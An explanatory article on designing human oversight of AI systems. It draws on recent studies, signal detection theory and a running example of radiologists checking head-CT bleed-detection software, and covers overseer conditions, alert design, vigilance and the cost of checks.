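# Designing Effective Human Oversight for Human-AI Teams: Desired Properties, Requirements and Tests

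## What an oversight system is and when it counts as effective

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. Radiologists do this when they check a scan that software has marked as normal, air traffic controllers when they reject a flight path that a program recommends, and people with diabetes when they override the dose their insulin pump suggests. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, although researchers dispute how well it works. The person who does this job is the overseer. What an overseer can achieve also depends on the screen, the alarm settings, the number of cases per hour and the rules about who may switch the system off. The people, tools, procedures and authority together make up the oversight system.

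*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for action. Because oversight must be deliberate, a hospital that relies on a nurse happening to notice an odd result has no oversight, even though the nurse may save a patient. Someone has to be assigned to the task, trained for it and given a place in the organisation. The framework grew out of a week-long seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), classes training and good interfaces as things that enable oversight, not as oversight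 itself. It also describes oversight as the last layer of protection, heavily dependent on the other safeguards.

### The task, the oversight and the loop between them

Gaube and colleagues separate the work people do with the AI (the task layer) from the work of watching it (the oversight layer). The task layer includes the task itself, the AI system, any people who use it, and the organisation's rules and constraints. The oversight layer likewise includes an oversight task, overseers, their organisation and, usually, supporting technology such as a warning system.

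One of their worked examples is a hospital that uses AI to look for acute haemorrhage, or bleeding, on head CT scans. The software analyses each scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. It can also move suspicious cases up the radiologist's worklist and draft the report. It performs worse when the patient has moved or has had surgery, when calcium deposits make the scan harder to interpret, and when the scanner or the patients differ from those in its training data. A missed bleed can delay neurosurgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. In the task layer, radiologists and emergency clinicians read the images and decide what to do. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the software's performance over time.

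Oversight runs as a control loop. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do (possibly nothing) and intervene, and the effects of the intervention become part of what they monitor next. Gaube and colleagues argue that most organisations need this loop on at least three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks across many cases to prevent future harm, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In the head-CT case the loop looks like this:

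| Step | Real-time: reporting radiologist | Systemic: senior radiologists and safety team | Compliance: compliance officers and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Compares the AI's flags and scores with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans | Tracks alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly | Reads audit findings and reports of adverse events |
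| Assess risk | How likely and how serious is harm to this patient? | Is this drift or chance, and how many patients does it affect? | Does the failure breach the approved use of the device? |
| Decide | Accepts, rejects or ignores the output; fixed escalation rules cover critical findings | Weighs the evidence in a safety board or governance committee | Follows formal legal procedure |
| Intervene | Corrects the report, looks again, asks for a second opinion | Retrains the model, changes the protocol, limits or suspends the tool | Orders retraining, restricts or withdraws approval |

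A radiologist can catch one missed bleed but cannot tell from single cases that the software misses more bleeds in one group of patients. A safety team can see that pattern in a monthly review, but too late to help the patients already affected. The two levels of oversight therefore need a channel between them, so that a radiologist who keeps correcting the same error can report it to someone with the power to restrict the tool. The same person can also both use the AI and oversee it, as a radiologist does when making a diagnosis with it, and this causes much of the confusion about who is in which loop.

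### In the loop and on the loop

People use "human in the loop" for anything from an annotator who labels training examples to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes being in the loop from being on the loop by the human's causal role rather than a spatial image. A human is in the loop, like a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop, like a switch, if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. If the human is absent, a process that requires approval stops, while one that only allows a veto continues.

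The head-CT hospital uses both arrangements. A report cannot go out until the radiologist signs it, so the radiologist is in the loop for the report. The software reorders the worklist on its own, and the radiologist can reorder it again, so the same radiologist is on the loop for the order of cases. Whether the system has a human in the loop therefore depends on which output is meant.

Suppose the radiologist signs a whole shift's AI-drafted reports without opening the images. Every report still depends on the signature, but Baum and Laux conclude that such a person is in the loop without providing oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the operation consciously and to intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially. A radiologist who signs out of routine isn't monitoring. In the opposite case, an overseer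 watches closely and rightly leaves the output alone. This vigilance changes nothing in the causal chain, but the overseer would have resisted a defective output, and Baum and Laux consider such vigilance a large part of effective oversight. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of whether oversight is taking place.

Baum and Laux also hold that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, which goes further than the wording of their definition. They argue that a radiologist who studies every image before a compulsory signature, and who would ordinarily count as an overseer, holds two roles at once. These roles conflict, because someone who must keep the process moving may lose critical distance from it. They recommend an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level, or tools that show where the human disagrees with independent benchmarks. The label matters little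 for design. An approval step shows that a person was present, but a designer needs separate evidence that the person checks. Usage also varies outside this group, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* classifies even trivial monitoring as "in the loop".

Overseers on the loop can work synchronously, with the chance to intervene before an output takes effect, or asynchronously, reviewing past operation and changing what the system does next. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studies asynchronous oversight by eight university tutors, who spent a three-month lecture period reviewing chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The students had already received any wrong answers the tutors found.

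Anticipatory oversight happens before the system acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents need it because they plan and carry out many steps on their own. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines a number of meetings, each for a sensible reason, but mostly with students who wanted supervision. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing the pattern afterwards would be too late for the students who lost their meetings. The research leader should instead write down beforehand the agent's purposes, limits, relevant values and conditions for calling a human, then inspect the results and revise. Those conditions still rely on reactive oversight, so the difficulties of noticing a problem and stepping in remain.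 If the technology cannot support this arrangement for a high-risk agent, Baum and colleagues would postpone deployment.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

An overseer needs more than the right position in the process. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk. They conclude that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to achieve this.

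An overseer has causal power when they can sufficiently influence the relevant part of the world, whether that is the system, its output or its effects. An alert, well-informed worker beside a factory robot with a broken stop button lacks only causal power. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A robot may need a stop button, but for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a ranking and report the fault to the provider. The tutors had a mild version of this problem because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before using it, and updated the assistant with it only once. They remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

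Epistemic access is sufficient, but not necessarily perfect, knowledge of one's decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. In the head-CT hospital, a radiologist could lose it because of one missing message. Suppose a scan never reaches the AI server, a failure that Gaube and colleagues list, and the worklist shows it exactly like a scan that the AI has cleared. The radiologist is alert, has the power to move the scan to the top and would want to, but does not know that the AI never analysed it.

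Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course of action in the situation and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The example does not isolate the condition very well, since someone whose mind has wandered also loses track of the vehicles, and Sterz and colleagues accept that a loss of self-control can cause the other conditions to fail too. A clearer case would be an overseer who sees the fault, knows the remedy and wants to apply it, but freezes. Acting quickly does not by itself rule out self-control, since they count a worker who slams the stop button by reflex as self-controlled.

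An overseer has fitting intentions for the role if they want to reduce risks and give the interests of users and others due weight. A racist who oversees an admissions tool and overwrites the results of highly ranked people of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Ordinary conflicts of interest can have a similar but weaker effect. For example, a hiring manager who must both invite only the best candidates and correct unfair rankings may find that fairness requires inviting someone who looks less suitable on paper.

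On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. If an organisation appoints someone who lacks the power or the knowledge to prevent a harm, it has not transferred moral responsibility for that harm to them, even if their job description assigns it to them.

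### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective "if and only if" all four conditions hold. They argue that a human can usually mitigate a risk reliably only if an action is available and the person can perform it, knows about it and wants to take it. This argument supports the claim that the conditions are necessary, but the claim that they are sufficient is more a proposal than a derived result.

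The four conditions are better read as describing a capacity to catch errors "reliably", which a single failure does not refute. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and someone with a strong capacity to catch errors will still miss one occasionally. For example, a rested, conscientious radiologist with full authority over the report can study a scan, agree with the AI that there is no bleed, and miss a faint one. One could conclude that the radiologist knew too little and therefore lacked epistemic access. However, if every failure proves that a condition was missing, the claim that the conditions make oversight effective is true by definition, and nobody can check the conditions in advance.

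The reverse problem arises when an overseer prevents harm by luck. Suppose a bored overseer accidentally leans on the stop button just as a robot arm swings towards a colleague. This averts the harm without any knowledge or intention on the overseer's part, but it cannot be relied on to happen again, so it is not a counterexample to a claim about reliable mitigation. Gaube and colleagues' outcome measure, a lower likelihood and severity of harm, likewise concerns risk over many cases.

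Of the proposed conditions for effective oversight, fitting intentions seem the least likely to be necessary. A radiologist who cares only about embarrassing a software vendor might still work tirelessly to find the software's errors, and patients would benefit for as long as the grudge lasted. There are two possible answers to this example, though neither is fully satisfying. One is that the radiologist does intend to find errors, which is close enough to what the role requires. The other is that protection that depends on a grudge is too fragile to count as reliable.

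The conditions are harder to apply in practice because they describe one person, while much oversight involves several. For example, a radiologist may notice that the AI often misses bleeds after surgery but have no authority to restrict the tool, while the governance committee that has this authority sees no scans. They can deal with the fault together only if there is a working reporting channel between them. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk if each meets the conditions. They leave out group responsibility for simplicity and say that the definition could be adapted.

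People who each meet the four conditions can still fail together. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in a hiring example, they found a risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers, each of whom might leave a problem to the other. The conditions are a good way to examine a single role, but whether the oversight system works also depends on the links between roles, which need to be examined separately.

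How effective oversight needs to be depends on its goal. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the human or the AI would alone. A hospital that wants a safety net should not fail its overseers for missing the third. The legal working group in Langer and colleagues concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement that legal criteria alone cannot supply, so someone has to decide how many missed bleeds are tolerable and be accountable for that decision.

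### From a desired property to something testable

"Effective" is too general to guide design, so designers need to move from a desideratum to a requirement and then to a design criterion. A desideratum is a property an oversight system should have. A requirement states what a particular system or person must do, and a design criterion adds a measure, a threshold and conditions. For the scan that never reached the AI server, the desideratum is that overseers can detect failures. A requirement would be that the worklist marks every scan the AI has not analysed. A design criterion might be that, in a simulated night shift at normal caseload, radiologists identify at least 95 per cent of the unanalysed scans within one minute of opening the worklist. These figures are illustrative, and a hospital would have to justify its own. Legal texts can mix these levels. Sterz and colleagues point out,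 for example, that the AI Act lists a concrete stop button alongside a vague duty to enable understanding.

The conditions for a good overseer translate into five desired properties of the system around that person. Epistemic access yields two of them, detectability and understandability, because noticing a cue and interpreting it can fail separately. Detectability means that signs of a fault are available and the overseer can pick them out. Understandability means the overseer can work out what those signs imply about the AI and the risk.

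Safe intervention builds on causal power by also requiring that the action not cause new harm. A factory robot can often be stopped safely, but Gaube and colleagues note that in air traffic control, aircraft cannot be stopped in mid-flight while someone decides what to do.

Timeliness matters across the conditions. A warning that leaves the overseer only a few seconds may not give them enough time to understand it, and an override that is available for only a split second gives them hardly any causal power.

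The last desired property is a workable role, meaning that a normal person has enough authority, attention and time to do the job day after day, and some reason to want to do it well. Self-control and fitting intentions depend on it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to research on work design and suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, though no designer can rule out ill will. Faas and colleagues go further and treat a badly designed job as one of the ways oversight can fail.

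## Detecting errors: the signals an overseer needs

An overseer can correct an error only after noticing it. In the head-CT hospital, the overseer must pick out a few faulty outputs from many sound ones, often on inconclusive evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. The theory separates how well an overseer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence the overseer needs before reporting an error (the threshold). Low sensitivity and a high threshold can each cause an overseer to miss too many errors, but they need different remedies.

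### Sensitivity and threshold

Each output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Faulty outputs give more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the overseer flags an output when the evidence passes a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs the overseer flags by mistake. Sensitivity is

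d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. An overseer who flags faulty and sound outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0 and might as well toss a coin.

Suppose the head-CT software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and a radiologist checks them with H = 0.80 and F = 0.05, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. The radiologist catches 16 errors, misses 4 and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound outputs. Only 16 of the 65 flags, about a quarter, are correct. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so even a careful radiologist with a low false-alarm rate flags more sound outputs than faulty ones.

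Real overseers can do much worse. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29 per cent of the errors that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off.

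Judging an overseer requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, since someone who flags everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that tests of people who check AI-assisted work reward suspicion if they score only hits. It also describes a correction for small tests. An overseer who catches all ten errors in a test has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. Adding a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors gives 10.5/11, or about 0.95, which has a finite z. The same correction applies to false alarms.

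### When flagging does net good

Let p be the AI's error rate, b the benefit of a correct intervention compared with letting the error stand, and c the cost of a wrong one. Per output, the overseer makes a correct intervention with probability pH and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)F. Compared with accepting every output, intervening therefore does net good when

pHb > (1 − p)Fc

For the radiologist, 0.016b must exceed 0.049c, so the benefit of catching an error must be more than about three times the harm of a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet if a false alarm only prompts a second look and a missed bleed delays neurosurgery, but harder if a false alarm leads to unnecessary treatment. The inequality omits the effort of checking and assumes that the radiologist corrects every error they flag.

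The table compares this radiologist with three alternatives, each for 1,000 outputs with 20 errors. The last row applies the rates from *EduPanel* to this case.

| Overseer | H | F | d′ | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Net good if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologist | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 3.1c |
| Same sensitivity, lower threshold | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 19 | 196 | 9% | 10.3c |
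| Higher sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 19 | 49 | 28% | 2.6c |
| Rates from *EduPanel* | 0.44 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 9 | 98 | 8% | 11.1c |

Lowering the threshold catches three more errors but raises 147 more false alarms, so it is an improvement only if b is more than 49 times c. Yet oversight at the lower threshold does more good than harm once b is more than about 10 times c. Showing that oversight does net good therefore doesn't show that the threshold is right. In general, the best policy is to flag an output when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p × c/b times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one. If the evidence from faulty and sound outputs follows two normal curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, the original radiologist's threshold is best when b is about 18 times c, so a hospital that puts the ratio at 100 should want its radiologists to flag more.

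Designers can raise overseers' sensitivity by showing earlier scans and the patient's history beside the AI's output, giving overseers practice on the software's typical errors, or adding an independent measurement. The threshold depends more on how often overseers encounter errors, whether managers complain more about misses or about false alarms, and the wording of the interface's warnings. Telling overseers to "be more critical" is likely to lower their threshold without changing their sensitivity.

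### Available, noticed and correctly interpreted

Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. For example, the head-CT software performs worse on patients who have had surgery, so a record of recent surgery is a cue that its output may be wrong. If the record sits in a separate hospital system, the cue is effectively unavailable. If the worklist shows it in small grey type among twenty other fields, a busy radiologist may not notice it. A radiologist who does notice it may not know that surgery makes the software less reliable. Connecting the systems would address the first problem, redesigning the screen the second, and training the radiologist the third.

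The last step can fail even when experts have most of what they need. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. They told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but lowered its accuracy every ten recordings, from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and 0. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound came from a different recording than the audio.

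Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants accepted 42 per cent of its errors there. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly. Participants must also have rejected at least 9 per cent of the AI's correct answers in the first block, since they scored below its 90 per cent accuracy.

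Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Their unaided accuracy didn't decline significantly over the session, so they could still hear the difference well enough. But they did worse after seeing the advice, and in the last block they scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Their confidence in their own answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants took the disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. The AI's accuracy collapsed over just 40 recordings, always presented in the same order, and few of the participants were cardiologists, so the exact figures may not carry over to a clinic. Still, people who cannot tell that an AI's accuracy has fallen from 90 per cent to zero are unlikely to notice a slow drift.

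Interpretation also depends on who seems to have made the error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise wrongly graded 5 out of 10, and told them that either a colleague or an AI had graded it. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so any teacher could work out the fair grade. When the fair grade was 8, making the 5 too harsh, the teachers' own grades differed from it by an average of 1.39 points if they were told a colleague had graded the exercise and 1.59 if they were told an AI had. In a regression, the difference between the two groups was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the fair grade was 2, making the 5 too lenient, the label made no significant difference. An overseer can thus be good at correcting an AI's leniency and poor at correcting its harshness, which a single hit rate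 for all errors would hide.

### Unfairness that no single case reveals

Some faults cannot be detected from any individual output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which an AI tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which may fall below a minimum the provider has set. An overseer who reads the 20 applications one at a time could find every decision defensible.

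The groups in this example are too small to prove much, since inviting one more woman would close the gap. The difference in rates is only about half its standard error. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men and the same rates, it would be nearly five standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance. Aggregating cases therefore makes an overseer more sensitive to this kind of fault, just as a sharper image makes an overseer more sensitive to a bleed.

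But whether the gap is unfair depends on the standard of fairness, and standards can conflict. If the two groups differ in relevant qualifications, a tool that treats equally qualified applicants alike will produce unequal selection rates. Langer and colleagues therefore regard choosing a standard as part of applying signal detection theory to unfairness. Without a standard, nobody can tell which of the overseer's flags are hits and which are false alarms.

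The same problem arises in the hospital. Suppose that 4 of the software's 20 errors fall on a group of 100 patients and the other 16 on the remaining 900. The error rate is then 4 per cent in the group and 1.8 per cent outside it. A table of error rates by group would show the difference if the hospital records who belongs to the group and finds out which outputs were wrong. Even then, if the true error rate in the group were 2 per cent, chance alone would produce four or more errors about one time in seven. The safety team must also set a threshold. If it checks 20 groups every month with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, it should expect one false alarm a month.

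### Rare errors and long watches

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate. This prevalence effect also occurs in trained radiologists and security officers.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, measured how often people miss rare cases in images of white blood cells. When 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51 per cent of those images, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Taking a majority vote among several reviewers slightly increased the miss rate. If each reviewer independently catches an error with probability q, a majority of three catches it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which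 is lower than q whenever q is below one half. Accepting any single reviewer's flag would catch more errors, but it would also accept every reviewer's false alarms.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20 per cent of the images participants had to label. The researchers mixed in other images on which participants received feedback, and varied the share of cancerous cells among these. When that share was also 20 per cent, individuals missed 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 per cent of the healthy ones. When it was 50 per cent, they missed fewer cancerous cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones.

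This agrees with earlier attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises. Of seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they too increased false alarms. Mixing known errors into an overseer's work could have the same effect, but it mostly shifts the overseer's threshold for reporting an error.

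Asking for a probability preserves more information than asking for a yes or no. In the field experiment, the researchers collected probabilities, corrected each participant's typical bias, averaged nine judgements per image and corrected the average again. When 20 per cent of the cells in the feedback images were cancerous, this reduced the miss rate to about 9 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. Averaging nine yes-or-no answers gave a miss rate of 28 per cent. The correction needs images with known answers, and nine reviewers per case is more than most oversight systems can provide.

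When errors are rarer, an overseer should demand more evidence before flagging one, provided the harm from each miss and each false alarm stays the same. The formula for the best threshold contains (1 − p)/p, where p is the error rate, so the threshold should be higher at an error rate of 2 per cent than at 50 per cent. Becoming stricter is a mistake when the overseer adapts to the rarity of errors but gives too little weight to the harm a miss would do.

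People also miss more signals the longer they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research, beginning with Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which detections declined markedly after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that the detection rate alone cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter threshold. Suppose the radiologist's hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60 over a shift, so the radiologist catches 12 of the 20 errors. If the threshold becomes stricter while sensitivity stays the same, false alarms drop from 49 to about 13. If the radiologist stops looking at a quarter of the cases, false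 alarms drop to about 37. If sensitivity alone declines, false alarms can stay at 49.

Klein and Feltmate find good evidence that thresholds often become stricter during a watch. They warn that when false alarms are already close to zero, a stricter threshold can look like a loss of sensitivity, but they don't accept that sensitivity never declines. Most of this evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks in which an event may occur every few seconds. Reading a scan is slower and more varied, so a hospital should measure how its readers' performance declines before deciding how long a watch can be.

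### Alerts, confidence scores and worklists

Software that flags likely errors may help overseers who miss rare ones, but it has the same base-rate problem as they do. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a test on 800 consecutive reports, of which 14.6 per cent contained an error. In that test, 56.5 per cent of the model's flags were right. If only 2 per cent of reports contained an error and the model kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, about 13 per cent of its flags would be right.

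Alerts also change how people judge cases that are not flagged. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 non-experts search mammograms, 10 per cent of which showed cancer. A warning tool flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. Overall, participants missed more cancers when the tool had not flagged them and raised more false alarms on images it had flagged. The warnings mainly shifted participants' threshold for reporting cancer and had no significant overall effect on sensitivity.

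Participants missed the fewest cancers when the tool displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger when the tool displayed a verdict on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, participants missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. The study had no group without the tool, so we cannot tell from it whether the warnings helped overall.

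These results suggest leaving a reassuring "no bleed found" label off the head-CT worklist. The worklist would still have to mark scans the software never analysed, so that a blank always means the software analysed the scan and found no bleed.

The order of work may also matter. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers, with no increase in false alarms, when they searched an image before seeing the tool's marks. Few people used the tool when it was optional. Schlicker and colleagues found no such benefit from judging first. The results may differ because a mark on an image gives people another place to look, whereas a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" only shows that the AI disagrees. Testing the order in each setting seems safer than making it a rule that people judge first.

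Confidence scores offer a finer signal than an alert. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an interface that shades each word of a language model's answer by the model's uncertainty. The software averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to a word's fragments, converts the average back into a probability and subtracts it from 1. A word whose three fragments had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets an uncertainty of 0.29. Readers can set a detection threshold so that only words with uncertainty above it stand out.

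These scores measure how predictable a word was to the model, not whether the statement is true. In an AI-drafted CT report, "no acute haemorrhage" may be the most predictable phrase and still be wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that research on confidence scores has found inconsistent benefits.

Prioritisation has a related weakness. Moving suspicious scans up the worklist helps patients whose bleeds the software detects, but a scan with a missed bleed gets a low score, so the radiologist reads it later and with less reason to suspect a bleed.

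### When the warning tool misses the same errors as the AI

A warning tool is useful to an overseer only if it catches errors that the AI makes. Suppose the hospital buys a second program to check the AI, and both were trained on scans from few post-surgical patients. The second program might detect 90 per cent of all bleeds and still flag only 8 of the 20 outputs that the AI got wrong. The overseer needs to know what share of the AI's errors the tool catches, which a general accuracy test doesn't measure. A confidence score from the AI itself is even less independent, because it comes from the same faulty reading of the scan.

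Such a tool can leave the hospital worse off than no tool. This illustration assumes that the radiologist catches 80 per cent of errors without the tool. With it, they catch 90 per cent of the errors it flags but only 40 per cent of the others, because they relax when it shows no warning. If the tool flags 8 of the 20 errors, the radiologist catches about 12 instead of 16. Under these assumptions, the tool would have to flag 16 of the 20 errors for the radiologist to catch as many as they would without it.

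Ordinary review of unflagged cases provides some protection against errors the software misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food-assistance payments in the United States, where the software cannot detect some types of error. When reviewers checked only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reached the target with software that flagged every error of the types it could detect. When reviewers also checked unflagged cases in the ordinary way, 25 reached it with software that flagged only 60 per cent of those errors.

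A hospital would need to review many unflagged scans to learn much about a blind spot. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the tool flags 8 of them along with 49 sound outputs, the remaining 943 outputs contain 12 errors. A random sample of 100 of those has more than a one in four chance of containing no errors, even if the reviewer overlooks nothing. The safety team would have to combine several months of samples, or sample more heavily from scans on which both programs are likely to be weak, such as those taken after surgery.

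## Understanding what the AI is doing

An overseer who notices a suspicious output still has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Suppose the head-CT software finds no bleed in a patient who had brain surgery last month. The radiologist needs to know the software's general limits, such as its weakness on scans taken after surgery. They also need to know its present state (whether it analysed every slice of this scan), the grounds for this output (which regions it scored, and how highly) and the likely effects of each possible intervention (who will wait longer if this scan moves to the top of the list).

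*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos et al., 2025) reviews twelve articles on automation in safety-critical industries. One proposes that users should be able to ask why the system did A rather than B, when it fails or succeeds, when they can trust it and how they can correct its errors. These questions cover the system's limits, the grounds for its actions and the ways users can intervene, but not its present state, which matters whenever the system keeps running while the overseer thinks.

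### Perceiving, comprehending and projecting

Human-factors researchers call a person's grasp of what is going on situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 account divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, apply this account to people who supervise AI agents. An interface has to supply something different at each level:

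| Level | For the radiologist | For a programmer supervising a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The software's result, whether it analysed the whole scan, and the recent surgery | Which files the agent changed and which tests it ran |
| Comprehend | How often the software misses bleeds after surgery, and an earlier scan for comparison | Which requirements no test has covered |
| Project | When someone will read this scan if it stays where it is, and which patients wait if it moves up | What the change will affect once it goes live, and whether anyone can undo it |

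An interface can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records while analysing data. A full log shows the deletion, which is enough for perception. But the reader must also realise that the results now describe a different population and foresee how this affects the conclusion.

Better AI can make situation awareness harder to maintain. Saghafian and colleagues describe Endsley's "automation conundrum": as automation becomes more reliable, operators pay less attention to it, know less about its state and are less able to step in when it fails.

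### Explanations and checkable evidence

AI systems often give reasons with their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining why an answer is correct from explaining why the model produced it. Chatbots usually offer the first kind of explanation, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer and can make a wrong answer sound right.

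Evidence is something the overseer can use to test the output. To recognise it, the overseer can ask whether it would look different if the output were wrong. For example, if the software flags a possible bleed and marks the region on the scan, the radiologist can look there and see either blood or a calcium deposit. A paragraph about normal anatomy in an AI-drafted report doesn't help in this way, because the software could write the same paragraph about a scan with a missed bleed.

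However, marks help only with findings that the software reports. When it reports no bleed, it has nothing to mark, so the useful evidence is about what it could check, such as which slices it analysed and how badly movement blurred them.

An explanation can also accidentally contain evidence that helps readers judge the answer. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, an AI answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. A reader who divided the two numbers could reject the answer without knowing anything about South America.

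### When a check is worth its cost

The condition for useful intervention in the previous section left out the effort of checking. As before, p is the AI's error rate, H the overseer's hit rate and b the loss avoided by catching an error. Let k be the cost of one check. If false alarms cost nothing, a check pays when

p × H × b > k

With an error rate of 0.02, a hit rate of 0.8 and a loss of 500 units, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 units, so it is worthwhile at a cost of 5 units but not at 10. At a cost of 10, it would be worthwhile only if the error rate rose above 0.025 or the loss above 625 units, with the other figures unchanged.

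False alarms reduce the value of a check by (1 − p) × F × c, where F is the false-alarm rate and c is the cost of each false alarm. If F is 0.05 and c is 50 units, the reduction is about 2.5 units. The check is then worth about 5.5 units, so the one that costs 5 is only just worthwhile.

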